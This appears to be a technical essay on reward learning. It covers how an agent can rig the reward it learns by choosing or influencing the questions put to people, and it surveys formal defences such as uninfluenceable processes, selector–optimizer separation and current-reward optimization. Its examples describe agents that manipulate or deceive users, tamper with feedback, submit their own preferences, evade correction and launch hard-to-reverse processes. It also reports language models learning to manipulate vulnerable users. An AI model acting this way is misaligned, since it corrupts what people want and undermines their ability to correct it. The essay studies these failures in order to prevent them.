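# Separating query selection from reward optimization as a defense against rigged reward learning

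## How an agent can rig the reward it learns by choosing the questions

### Learning a reward from human answers

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A rule called the reward function assigns a number to what the agent does. A programmer can write this rule in one line for a board game, by giving one point for a win, but nobody knows how to write it for cleaning a table or giving a helpful answer. Programmers who try usually end up with a simple stand-in, and agents often find ways to score well on it without doing the task.

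In reward learning, a program estimates the reward function people have in mind from their answers to questions about behaviour, so no one has to write the function by hand. Each question is a *query*, usually about which of two behaviours is better. The *reward model* is the resulting estimate. The *optimizer*, or *policy*, chooses actions to maximize the reward that the model predicts. The *selector* is the part of the system, or the rule, that decides which query comes next.

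Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled this idea up to modern neural networks. Three processes run side by side in their system. The policy plays an Atari game or moves a simulated robot. The system cuts that behaviour into clips of one to two seconds and shows pairs of clips to a person, who picks the better one. A neural network then adjusts its reward estimate $\hat r$ to fit the choices so far, on the assumption that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

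$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp \sum \hat r(\text{clip 1})}{\exp \sum \hat r(\text{clip 1}) + \exp \sum \hat r(\text{clip 2})}$$

Each sum adds up the rewards from every moment of a clip, so a larger gap in total reward makes the choice more predictable. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched agents trained on the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes the equivalent formula by which language models now learn from human feedback, with two responses to a prompt replacing the two clips.

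Human feedback has to continue while the policy trains. Christiano and colleagues tried the simpler approach of collecting all the answers first and optimizing afterwards, and it worked badly. In the game Pong, agents with feedback only from the start of training sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless identical volleys. As a policy improves, it also reaches situations that the early clips never covered, where the reward model's predictions are unreliable. Language models can be trained online too. In the setting of *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), the current policy generates new material for comparison in every round, and the reward estimate and the policy change together.

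### Human answers as a target

When an agent learns its reward while optimizing it, its actions can affect the answers that determine that reward. An agent that plans far enough ahead can then raise its score by influencing those answers. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard formal treatment of this problem, and most of the concepts below come from it.

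*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies a closely related problem called feedback tampering. In its example, an agent on a small grid is meant to gather diamonds, but its initial reward function wrongly rewards it for gathering rocks. Visiting the user corrects the error. The grid also contains two switches that set the reward for rocks and for diamonds. An optimal standard agent sets both switches to +1 and gathers all the rocks and diamonds.

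Language models have shown similar behaviour in training. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users and found that manipulation and deception emerged reliably. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the experiment is much weaker evidence about how often real people would be manipulated than about what such training rewards.

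An agent that chooses its own questions may not need switches or lies to rig the reward it learns, because people's answers depend on what they are asked. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports human studies in which one intervention changed only the question that people answered about pairs of behaviours. Their stated preferences moved towards the pattern the researchers were aiming for, although the effect was statistically significant only for particular patterns in particular settings. The researchers offer this as a way to collect better data, but an agent that wrote its own questions could influence answers in the same way.

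*Rigging is a form of wireheading*, a forum post that the 2020 paper cites, gives a very simple example. A bot earns reward for letting in users who supply the right password. It can also send messages so that it can ask users for the password. It earns the most reward by telling every user the password and then admitting them all.

### The parental-advice example

Armstrong and colleagues reduce the problem to a single decision, in which a child who does not know whether to become a banker or a doctor chooses one parent to ask. The parent gives a definite answer, and the child takes it as final. If the answer is "banker", the child adopts the reward function $R_B$, which rewards becoming a banker; if it is "doctor", the child adopts $R_D$, which rewards becoming a doctor. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so a child with $R_B$ gets a reward of 10 and a child with $R_D$ gets 1.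 The child can influence the answer only by choosing which parent to ask, since it cannot lie, threaten or plead.

In the formal version, the child has two actions, $M$ (ask the mother) and $F$ (ask the father), and can hear $B$ or $D$. A *history* lists the agent's actions and observations in order, so the possible histories here are $MB$, $MD$, $FB$ and $FD$. A reward-learning process $\rho$ assigns each reward function $R$ a probability $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$ given a complete history $h_n$. The child's process assigns probability 1 to $R_B$ after $MB$ or $FB$, and to $R_D$ after $MD$ or $FD$.

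There are four possible environments. In $\mu_{BD}$, for instance, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor"; $\mu_{BB}$, $\mu_{DB}$ and $\mu_{DD}$ follow the same pattern, with the mother's answer first. The child's prior $\xi$ assigns each environment a probability. A policy $\pi$ then has the value

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R(h_n)$$

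The problem starts in the inner sum, which scores each history by the reward function the agent holds at the end of that history. An agent can therefore raise its score either by getting more reward under a given function or by ending up with a function that assigns higher rewards.

Suppose the child already knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". Asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1, so a child that maximizes $V$ asks the mother. It learns nothing from her answer, but it has chosen its own reward function by choosing whom to ask.

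### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

To say exactly what went wrong, Armstrong and colleagues average over reward functions, which one can add and scale like vectors. The expected reward function after a complete history is

$$e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R$$

A process is **unriggable** for the prior $\xi$ if, from every partial history $h_m$ onwards, the quantity

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

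is the same for every policy $\pi$. Otherwise the process is **riggable**. Under an unriggable process the agent can still choose how much to learn, but it cannot push the average result in any direction.

*Learning and manipulating learning*, a plain-language companion to the paper, links this condition to conservation of expected evidence, the principle that nobody can expect future evidence to move their beliefs in a particular direction. Suppose someone tosses a coin and covers it. An agent that looks at the coin becomes certain how it landed, but its expected belief before looking is still 50–50. An agent that turns the coin to heads by hand also becomes certain, but it violates the principle because it could predict that it would end up believing heads.

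**Uninfluenceable** is a stronger condition. It requires that facts about the environment settle the reward function, and that the agent's history serve only as evidence about those facts. Formally, there must be a distribution $\eta$, which gives probabilities of reward functions for each environment, such that for every $R$ and every complete history

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$$

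The child's rule for turning answers into reward functions can fall into any of these classes, depending on what the child believes about its parents.

| Prior over the parents' answers | Expected reward function if the child asks the mother | If the child asks the father | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| They surely disagree: $\mu_{BD}$ has probability 1 | $R_B$ | $R_D$ | Riggable |
| They answer independently: each environment has probability 1/4 | $(R_B + R_D)/2$ | $(R_B + R_D)/2$ | Unriggable, influenceable |
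| They always agree: $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{DD}$ have probability 1/2 each | $(R_B + R_D)/2$ | $(R_B + R_D)/2$ | Uninfluenceable |

When the parents always agree, assigning $R_B$ to $\mu_{BB}$ and $R_D$ to $\mu_{DD}$ gives a suitable $\eta$. The right career is already fixed before the agent asks, and either parent can report it.

When the parents answer independently, no $\eta$ works. After $MB$ the child is certain of $R_B$, while $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{BD}$ are equally likely. The formula can yield that certainty only if $\eta$ gives $R_B$ probability 1 in both environments. After $FD$ the child is certain of $R_D$, while $\mu_{DD}$ and $\mu_{BD}$ are equally likely, so $\eta$ must also give $R_D$ probability 1 in $\mu_{BD}$, which is a contradiction. In $\mu_{BD}$, where the parents disagree, the child's career depends on which parent it asks, and no fact settled beforehand determines it.

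Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Averaged over all the histories a policy might produce, the agent's later beliefs about the environment equal its present beliefs, so the choice of policy doesn't affect the average. Commenting on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), the researcher Ryan Carey compared uninfluenceability to a treatment in statistics that has no effect on any individual, and unriggability to one whose effects average out to zero. The example of the independent parents fits this analogy well. Switching from mother to father changes the answer from banker to doctor in $\mu_{BD}$ and from doctor to banker in $\mu_{DB}$, and the two changes cancel.

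The child's rule is identical in all three rows of the table, so a designer cannot certify a learning rule as unriggable by inspecting the rule alone. Whether the rule can be rigged depends just as much on the agent's beliefs about how people will answer. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so a designer who wants these properties has to settle a great deal in advance.

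The later paper *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses similar terms for a different problem, in which people's own preferences change over time. There, "uninfluenceable" means that those preferences evolve under every policy as they would if the AI did nothing. In the parental example, the parents' opinions stay fixed, and only the reward function the child learns from them changes.

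### Manipulation without rigging: the chess example

The difference between unriggable and uninfluenceable reward learning can matter a good deal. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin flip decides both its side and its reward function. On heads, it plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins; on tails, it plays black and gets a reward of 1 if black wins. Before the flip, the agent may take an action that swaps the two reward functions without changing the sides. If it does and the coin lands heads, it plays white but gets the reward when black wins.

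The coin is fair, so each reward function has probability 1/2 whether or not the agent makes the swap, and the process is therefore unriggable. But losing a chess game on purpose is far easier than winning one, so an agent that maximizes reward makes the swap and then loses deliberately. This is the opposite of what the designer intended, and checking the average learned reward would not reveal the problem.

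An agent that words its own questions can rig the reward in a similar way whenever rewording a question reverses the answer but the reward model treats both wordings the same. If "yes" and "no" were equally likely at the start, the averages would again show no sign of rigging.

### Giving up reward with certainty

If the learning process is riggable, an agent may accept a result that is worse under every reward function it is considering. Armstrong and colleagues show this by returning to the example of parents who are certain to disagree and adding a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever reward function applies.

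| | Scored by $R_B$ | Scored by $R_D$ | What the child actually collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother ("banker") | 9 | 0 | 9, because it now holds $R_B$ |
| Ask the father ("doctor") | 10 | 1 | 1, because it now holds $R_D$ |

Asking the father scores one point higher in both scoring columns, but the child still asks the mother because 9 is more than 1. The child accepts a certain loss of one point in exchange for a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

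In general, one policy *sacrifices reward with certainty* to another at a given history if, according to every reward function the learning process could select, every outcome the first policy could lead to from there scores lower than every outcome the second could lead to. Armstrong and colleagues prove that if a process is unriggable, the policy that maximizes its value never makes such a sacrifice. They also prove that a process is riggable if and only if its reward functions can be relabelled so that the value-maximizing policy does make one.

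A relabelling changes the reward functions that the labels stand for but keeps the structure of the learning process, so the same histories still lead to the same labels. (It must be affine, meaning that it preserves weighted averages.) The proof constructs such a relabelling. In the example of the parents who disagree, let "banker" stand for a function that gives a reward of 1 after asking the mother and 2 after asking the father, and let "doctor" stand for one that gives −1 after asking the mother and 0 after asking the father. Under either function, asking the father earns exactly one point more. But a child who asks the mother learns the "banker" function and gets 1, while a child who asks the father learns the "doctor" function and gets 0, so the child asks the mother. In a longer interaction, the proof uses the same construction at the last point where the agent's choice can still shift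 the expected reward function.

This theorem shows that a bad relabelling exists, but not that a given riggable system will behave this way with the reward functions its designer has in mind. In the original example, with no penalty, the child rigs the answer and gives up nothing. But people use reward learning because they cannot write the reward functions down beforehand, so a guarantee that holds only for favourable reward functions is of little use to them. The absence of sacrifice is also weak reassurance, since the chess agent never sacrifices reward with certainty and still loses every game it can.

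### From unriggable back to uninfluenceable

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process with its prior, there is an uninfluenceable process, with its own set of environments and its own prior, that gives the same observation probabilities after any history and action and the same expected reward function after every complete history.

For the parents who answer independently, one such process assigns $\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ to $\mu_{BB}$, $\tfrac{3}{2}R_D - \tfrac{1}{2}R_B$ to $\mu_{DD}$, and $\tfrac{1}{2}R_B + \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ to the two environments in which the parents disagree. A child who hears "banker" from the mother is in $\mu_{BB}$ or $\mu_{BD}$ with equal probability, and the average of the two assigned functions is $R_B$. However, neither parent ever recommended $\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$. The solution is also not unique,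 since assigning $2R_B$ to $\mu_{BB}$, $2R_D$ to $\mu_{DD}$ and zero to the other two works equally well.

Sometimes the construction has to add environments that could not exist. In one variant, both parents write down their answers, then the child chooses which parent's answer counts and sees both notes. The equivalent uninfluenceable process needs twelve extra environments in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written.

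The converse is therefore a statement about averages. Two processes with the same expected reward functions have the same optimal policies, so the chess agent would still make the swap and throw the game even if its process were replaced with the uninfluenceable equivalent.

The balance that makes an influenceable process unriggable is also fragile. Armstrong's later post *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* points out that the independent parents qualify only because $\mu_{BD}$ and $\mu_{DB}$ are equally probable. If the child reads its mother's diary before asking, those probabilities will probably become unequal, and the choice of parent will then change the expected career. Strictly, a process that allows for the diary was never unriggable, because the definition covers every partial history. The post contrasts this with a case where a ghost possesses whichever parent the child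 asks and gives its own opinion. The two cases look identical to the child, with the same probability for every answer. But the ghost determines the answer whichever parent is asked, so reading its diary changes the probabilities for mother and father equally, and the process remains unriggable.

Even true uninfluenceability concerns only which reward function the agent ends up with. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent whose learning process is uninfluenceable may still have reason to get information by bad means, such as forcefully interrogating the user. A reader commenting on *Learning and manipulating learning* objects that a process that always selects "make the teacher smile" is unriggable, yet an agent that follows it has every reason to drug the teacher.

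### Letting someone else pick the question

The child can rig its career only if its reward comes from the answer and it controls whom it asks. Some existing systems do let the policy choose the questions. *ADAPT* (2025) describes an assistant that adapts to a user's preferences. A single policy chooses both the assistant's physical actions and its questions for the user, and its objective is to maximize reward. That reward depends on preferences the user already has, so a well-chosen question can reveal them without changing what counts as success. If the answers themselves defined the reward, as they do for the child, the policy would have a reason to choose questions whose answers would give it more reward.

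One remedy is to take away the agent's choice of whom to ask and leave the reward unchanged. Suppose a neighbour tosses a coin to decide which parent the child will ask. If the parents are certain to disagree, the expected reward function is $(R_B + R_D)/2$ whatever the child would have preferred, so the child can't act on the incentive to favour the mother. Armstrong and colleagues instead change the learned reward to the one that a fixed default policy would have led to.

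The coin solves the problem when the child has only one decision to make. A child with more decisions could talk to both parents beforehand or make sure that only the mother is home. In Christiano and colleagues' system, a separate rule already picks the queries by looking for pairs of clips on which several reward models disagree, but the policy produces all of the clips. How much influence over the answer does the optimizer lose when something else picks the question?

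## What separating the questioner from the optimizer means and guarantees

### Three things that separation can mean

How much influence the optimizer loses depends on what the designer has separated. "Separation" can refer to at least three arrangements, and a system can have any one of them without the others.

The selector may have its own objective, such as choosing the query expected to be most informative, while the optimizer pursues reward. This gives the selector no incentive to favour questions whose answers would increase the reward, but the optimizer may still control which queries are available. In Christiano and colleagues' system, for example, the policy produces all the clips from which queries are drawn.

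The selector may receive no input from the policy. The neighbour who tosses a coin to pick a parent is such a selector and needs no objective. But the child can still try to influence both parents before the toss.

Separation could also mean that the policy's actions cannot affect the answers. Suppose both parents write their career advice on cards and seal them before the child does anything. The child cannot change the advice, but if it knows that the parents disagree and is allowed to choose which card to open, it can still choose its career.

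Tossing a coin to choose between the sealed cards is close to what a designer would want, but the child might still leave the card unopened or interfere with the step that turns the card into a reward function.

### Four conditions that make a process uninfluenceable

Closing all of these gaps makes reward learning uninfluenceable, as Armstrong and colleagues define the term. Their paper does not list the four conditions below, but its definition follows from them in a few steps.

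1. Each query depends only on earlier answers and on a random seed that the agent does not control.
2. Each answer depends only on the query and the environment.
3. The learned reward depends only on the answers.
4. The selector asks every query, whatever the agent does.

The derivation counts the seed as part of the environment, along with any element of chance in how people answer. Each environment $\mu$ then settles everything except the agent's own actions. Write $\omega$ for the seed that $\mu$ contains, $q_i$ for the $i$-th query, and $x_i$ for its answer, recorded together with the question. Conditions 1 and 2 become

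$$q_i = s(x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, \omega), \qquad x_i = g(q_i, \mu)$$

where $s$ is the selection rule and $g$ describes how people answer. The seed alone determines the first query. The environment then determines the first answer, which together with the seed determines the second query, and so on to the last. Each environment therefore has exactly one possible list of answers, $X(\mu)$, and no policy can change it.

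By condition 3, the process gives each reward function $R$ a probability $f(R \mid X)$ that depends only on the list of answers $X$. Define $\eta$, the distribution that ties reward functions to environments, by $P(R \mid \eta, \mu) = f(R \mid X(\mu))$. Now take any complete history $h_n$. By condition 4, and because the agent observes the answers, $h_n$ contains the full list $X$. Any environment that would have produced a different list is incompatible with $h_n$ and has probability zero given that history. Every environment that still counts has $X(\mu) = X$, so

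$$\sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi) = f(R \mid X) \sum_\mu P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi) = P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$$

which is the definition of an uninfluenceable process. Such a process is also unriggable, so a reward-maximizing policy never sacrifices reward with certainty.

The argument requires only that the agent's prior $\xi$ give no weight to environments where the conditions fail. Within that limit, the argument holds whatever the agent believes about what people will say, a protection the child's original rule lacked.

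The result depends on how the seed is treated. Suppose the mother is certain to say "banker", the father is certain to say "doctor", and a neighbour's coin decides between them. If the list of environments contains only this one, $\mu_{BD}$, no suitable $\eta$ exists, because a single environment would have to give $R_B$ probability 1 after heads and probability 0 after tails. Splitting $\mu_{BD}$ into a version with heads and a version with tails solves the problem without changing the probability of anything the child might observe. Armstrong and colleagues do the same in their partial converse, where they replace the original environments with deterministic ones. The split works because the child cannot set the coin. The process would still be uninfluenceable if the child only knew how the coin would land, but a child who could also persuade a parent would then know which one to persuade.

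Adaptive rules, whose next query depends on earlier answers, satisfy the conditions just as precommitted schedules do. Suppose the rule is to ask the mother first, then the father if she says "banker" or an aunt if she says "doctor". The conversation can differ between environments, but only one is possible within each environment. However, an adaptive rule is more exposed if one of the conditions fails, because an agent that tampers with an early answer also changes the later questions.

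The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for the process to be uninfluenceable. If a child's parents always agree, letting the child choose which one to ask violates condition 1, but the process is still uninfluenceable. People who grow tired and answer later questions differently violate condition 2 as written, but this does no harm if the agent controls neither their tiredness nor the earlier questions.

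### What fails without each condition

If the agent influences the queries, it can rig the result, as a child can by choosing which of two disagreeing parents to ask. The wording of a question is part of the query. Everitt and colleagues imagine a robot that finds rocks easier to collect than diamonds. It tells its user that people who ask for rocks will enjoy luxury in the afterlife, then asks which the user prefers. A separate selector gives little protection if it decides only when to ask and leaves the wording to the robot.

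**If the agent influences the answers**, fixing the question does not prevent rigging. Suppose the rule is to ask the mother, who would say "doctor" if left alone. If the child leaves banking brochures on the kitchen table before she answers, she will say "banker". The child doesn't choose the question or the person asked, but its expected reward function is $R_B$ if it leaves the brochures and $R_D$ if it doesn't. Everitt and colleagues describe more extreme examples, including an agent that gives its user unlimited access to a drug that makes people approve of anything, and one that implants false memories of its own good deeds.

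**If something besides the answers affects the learned reward**, the agent can leave the questioning alone and change the reward afterwards. The chess player does this when it swaps its two reward functions before the coin toss. Everitt and colleagues also imagine a city where an AI manages public services according to preferences that residents submit through a website. The AI finds that it can submit preferences itself, and its own approvals gradually swamp the residents' views. The residents' answers haven't changed, but the learned reward now also depends on the AI's entries.

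**If the agent can prevent a query**, it may prefer to stay ignorant. Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid. The agent can walk to either parent, to a pile of money worth 10 under $R_B$, or to a stethoscope worth 1 under $R_D$. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. Until the agent asks a parent, it treats each reward function as 50% likely. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" and the agent knows it. Asking the father and then fetching the stethoscope would earn 0.7. The agent instead walks straight to the money, which it values at $\tfrac12 \times 10 - 0.1 = 4.9$. Under $R_D$, the reward function either parent would have given it, that walk is worth −0.1. Because the parents agree, the failure comes entirely from the option of not asking. An agent that can finish its task before the question arrives has the same option.

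None of the three arrangements called separation satisfies all four conditions. Giving the selector its own objective does not by itself satisfy any of them. Cutting off the policy's input to the selector secures condition 1, and putting the answers out of reach secures condition 2. The designer still has to protect the step from answers to reward and make sure that the questions are asked.

### Removing the ability and removing the incentive

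The four conditions remove the agent's ability to influence what it learns. A designer could instead leave the agent that ability but ensure that it gains nothing by using it. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase the reward it observes, so removing either the ability or the increase in reward removes the goal.

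Causal influence diagrams can represent both halves. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega et al., 2019) uses them to work out which parts of a situation an agent has an incentive to observe or control. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it maximizes, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a square means the agent has that information when it decides.

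For reward learning with a meddling agent, the important chain runs

$$\text{action} \to \text{query} \to \text{answer} \to \text{learned reward} \to \text{reward the agent maximizes}$$

with a further arrow straight from the action to the answer if the agent can work on the person. Influencing the answer can be an instrumental goal only if the answer lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward. Conditions 1, 2 and 4 break the path before the answer. A designer who wants to remove the incentive alone breaks it after the answer, by changing how the agent scores its plans.

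These two cuts give different protection against accidents. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that if no path leads from a decision to an outcome, the agent cannot cause that outcome, intentionally or otherwise. Removing the incentive rules out only deliberate influence, so an agent with no reason to change its user's answers may still change them as a side effect.

The formal definitions did not make this distinction at first. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticizes an earlier definition based on whether the agent would benefit from being able to set a variable however it liked. Under that definition, the child has an incentive to rewrite its parents' sealed cards even if it cannot open them. The later definitions include only what the agent's decisions can bring about.

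*Agent Incentives* (2021) shows that a diagram that omits a real causal link can lead to wrong conclusions about what an agent has an incentive to control. Drawing the selector as a separate circle, with no arrow from the policy, therefore proves nothing about a system in which the policy supplies the selector's candidates. In an accurate diagram, a missing path rules out an instrumental goal, but an existing path shows only that there could be one, because an arrow means that one thing *can* depend on another.

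Everitt and colleagues prefer to remove incentives. They accept that a designer could isolate or encrypt the reward function, but they do not expect such defences to hold indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most of them. The same doubt applies to using physical barriers to satisfy conditions 2 and 3. The argument for removing the ability is that it works whatever the agent's objective is, even if the designer got it wrong. The two approaches can be combined, and an agent is much easier to contain when it has no reason to attack the barrier.

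### Rocks, diamonds, an expert and a fool

The August 2019 version of Everitt and colleagues' paper adapts the grid of rocks and diamonds to agents that can choose their source of feedback. The agent pushes these objects into a goal area. The user's value for each kind of object is set randomly to +1 or −1 before the agent starts, and the agent does not know these values. It can ask an expert, who reports both values correctly, or a fool, who reports +1 for both. The reward model takes its values from whichever of them the agent visits.

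The user wants the agent to ask the expert and collect only the valuable objects. But after visiting the fool, the agent earns a point for every object it delivers, so it will usually get more reward by asking the fool and collecting everything. This is the same problem as the child's, except that the parents had no fact to report, while here the user has real preferences and one of the two sources is wrong about them.

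An appendix gives a simplified numerical example. The user wants diamonds, and the expert has already told the agent so. The agent has two actions left. Trying for a diamond succeeds 25% of the time, while gathering a rock always succeeds. The fool now always says "rock". The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it gathers the object named in the most recent feedback.

| Plan | Value to a standard agent | Value by the expert's answer |
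|---|---|---|
| Try for a diamond twice | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ask the fool, then gather a rock | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 |

The standard agent asks the fool even though it already has the right answer. It scores the rock by the reward function it will have when it picks it up, and it can predict that function before it sets out.

### Optimizing the current reward estimate

The right-hand column of the table suggests a remedy, which is to make the agent score all its plans by what it has learned so far. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimization and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. Let $S_k$ be the state of the world at step $k$, $m$ the final step, and $\hat r_k$ the reward estimate at step $k$. At step $t$, the two kinds of agent choose plans to maximize

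$$\text{standard: } \sum_{k=t}^{m} \hat r_k(S_k) \qquad\qquad \text{current-reward: } \sum_{k=t}^{m} \hat r_t(S_k)$$

The only difference is the subscript on $\hat r$. Later estimates do not appear in the current-reward agent's sum, so only the standard agent can raise its total by changing them.

The agent must therefore be able to compute the current reward model's score for an imagined state without visiting it. A prediction of future reward learned from experience is a poor substitute. If the agent has tampered with its reward by chance and received a high score, a good predictor will learn that tampering leads to high scores, and a planner that relies on this predictor will try to tamper again.

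Changing the subscript is not enough, however, because the result also depends on how today's agent treats the fact that tomorrow's agent will optimize tomorrow's estimate. An agent that plans for this change can foresee that a new answer would make its later self pursue different objects. That is bad by today's estimate, so the agent has an incentive to prevent the answer. Everitt and colleagues describe a variant of the grid in which the expert and the fool chase the agent to give their feedback. This kind of agent runs from both, and once one of them catches it, it flees only from the other.

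The other version plans as if all its future actions will serve $\hat r_t$, even though they will actually serve whatever estimate it holds after later feedback. Under this assumption, future answers cannot affect the reward it is maximizing, so it has no incentive to seek or avoid them. Everitt and colleagues call this agent "TI-unaware", where TI stands for time inconsistency, the tendency of an agent with changing goals to abandon its earlier plans.

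The false assumption has advantages. The agent does not resist new feedback, and its designer does not need a model of how trustworthy each source is or a barrier around the people who answer. It is also simpler to build than the aware version, which foresees its own changes. Designers do have to check which version they have built, because that may depend on the training method. Everitt and colleagues suggest that SARSA, a standard algorithm that learns from the actions the agent actually goes on to take, may naturally produce the aware version. Q-learning, which learns as if the agent will next take the action it rates highest, may naturally produce the unaware one.

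The guarantee assumes that the value the current estimate assigns to future states does not depend on future estimates, and that the estimate affects the world only through the agent's actions. The second assumption fails if other parties can read the agent's reward function and respond to it, for instance when they decide whether to make a contract with the agent.

People whose preferences change create a related problem. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, an agent that optimizes any single fixed reward function can still have an incentive to influence a person towards particular preferences. By its definition, the incentive exists when those preferences are the most likely ones at the end under any optimal policy, but would not have been if the person's preferences had developed naturally. Freezing the estimate prevents the agent from gaining by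 changing how it will be scored, but it may still gain by changing a person whose behaviour affects the things it is scored on.

### Where the current-reward agent resists correction

A *corrigible* system is one that its operators can correct. Everitt and colleagues require a corrigible agent to tolerate corrections, maintain its operators' ability to make them, and avoid starting things that would be hard to reverse. The unaware agent tolerates corrections but may fail the other two requirements.

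One example is an agent that can launch a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop. Under its current reward estimate, every diamond adds reward. The agent may understand its user well enough to predict that they won't want more than a million diamonds. It launches the process anyway, because it scores the action by its current estimate, which doesn't account for the user's later objection. The agent will willingly accept the correction when it comes, but the process will continue making diamonds.

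*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018), which the 2019 paper replaced, describes a similar case. A current-reward agent has worked out that people disapprove of stealing, but its reward model has not yet learned this. It goes ahead with a theft until someone notices and supplies the missing feedback. A standard agent might never have started, since it would expect the feedback to arrive and force it to change course. The current-reward agent's indifference to people's answers therefore has a serious drawback, because it leads the agent to ignore some of what it knows about their wishes.

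Indifference also makes the agent careless. On the grid with the two reward switches, an unaware agent will walk over them if they lie on its shortest path, even though this reverses its goals. It may also unintentionally cut off the user's means of giving feedback. Everitt and colleagues conclude that training the reward model must take priority over optimizing the policy, so that the model is always accurate enough to give a low score to any plan that takes control away from the user. This accuracy is hard to achieve while the model is still learning.

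Everitt and Hutter distinguish a *direct* incentive to corrupt feedback, where the agent corrupts it to mislead the reward model, from an *indirect* one, where the agent prefers the corrupting behaviour for some other reason. Optimizing the current estimate removes only the direct incentive. An indirect incentive can still arise by accident. If the feedback is a plain reward signal and the agent happens to corrupt it upwards, the reward model learns to assign high reward to the behaviour that caused the corruption, which gives the agent an incentive to repeat it.

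For choosing questions, the agent's main weakness is that it has no incentive to learn more about what its user wants. On the grid with the expert and the fool, it may wander at random until it reaches one of them. It usually finds the expert, but only because the expert is easier to reach by chance. Everitt and colleagues add that designers of real applications should make correct feedback much more likely than incorrect feedback. Because this kind of optimizer will not look for useful questions itself, it needs a separate selector. The selector in turn benefits from an optimizer that has no incentive to influence the answers, although the optimizer may still do so by accident.

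### A rule that cannot be steered can still ask the wrong person

Always asking the mother is the simplest way to satisfy condition 1. If the child cannot influence her answer, avoid the question or interfere with the result, the process is uninfluenceable. But the derivation doesn't show that she is the right authority on her child's career. A rule that always asked the father would also satisfy condition 1, and would produce the opposite result when the parents disagree. In their grid experiments, Armstrong and colleagues assume the mother's answer is correct and measure every agent against it.

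Suppose a fixed rule sends the agent to the fool every time. The fool always gives the same answer, so the agent cannot influence it, and all four conditions hold. The agent then delivers every object it can find. Each object is equally likely to be worth −1 or +1 to the user, so the deliveries are worth nothing on average. With the expert's answers, the agent would leave the unwanted objects alone and gain an average of half a point for each object on the grid. Learning from the fool still counts as uninfluenceable because the definition requires only that *some* $\eta$ connect environments to reward functions, and an $\eta$ that gives the same reward function in every environment qualifies.

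Even if the agent hears every source and judges for itself, the designer still has to decide how credible each source is. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent whose reward depends on the user's actual preferences, which it infers from feedback by Bayes' rule. This agent has good reason to consult the expert and no reason to consult a source it knows to be uninformative. But the designer must tell it how likely each source is to give each answer for any given preferences. The agent cannot learn this from the feedback alone, because it never observes the true preferences to compare with what people said. If the designer gives the expert and the fool equal credibility, the agent may ask both and average their answers.

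## Selecting questions by a fixed rule for informativeness

The optimizer cannot steer a selector that always queries the mother, but such a selector may choose queries whose answers the reward model can already predict. Many systems instead use an *acquisition function*, a formula that scores every candidate query, and choose the query with the highest score. The formula is fixed, but its scores change after each answer, so the rule is adaptive. The two best-known formulas are information gain, which measures how much an answer would reduce the reward model's uncertainty, and value of information, which measures how much it would help the optimizer. Only value of information depends on the size of the learned rewards.

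### Information gain

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, use information gain to choose which robot movements to show a person. Let $\omega$ stand for the person's unknown reward function, $Q$ for a query and $a$ for the answer. The score is the expected fall in uncertainty about $\omega$:

$$\mathrm{IG}(Q) = H(\omega) - \mathbb{E}_a\big[H(\omega \mid a, Q)\big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 0 for something certain and 1 for a fair coin toss. An equivalent formula starts from the answer:

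$$\mathrm{IG}(Q) = H(a \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[H(a \mid \omega, Q)\big]$$

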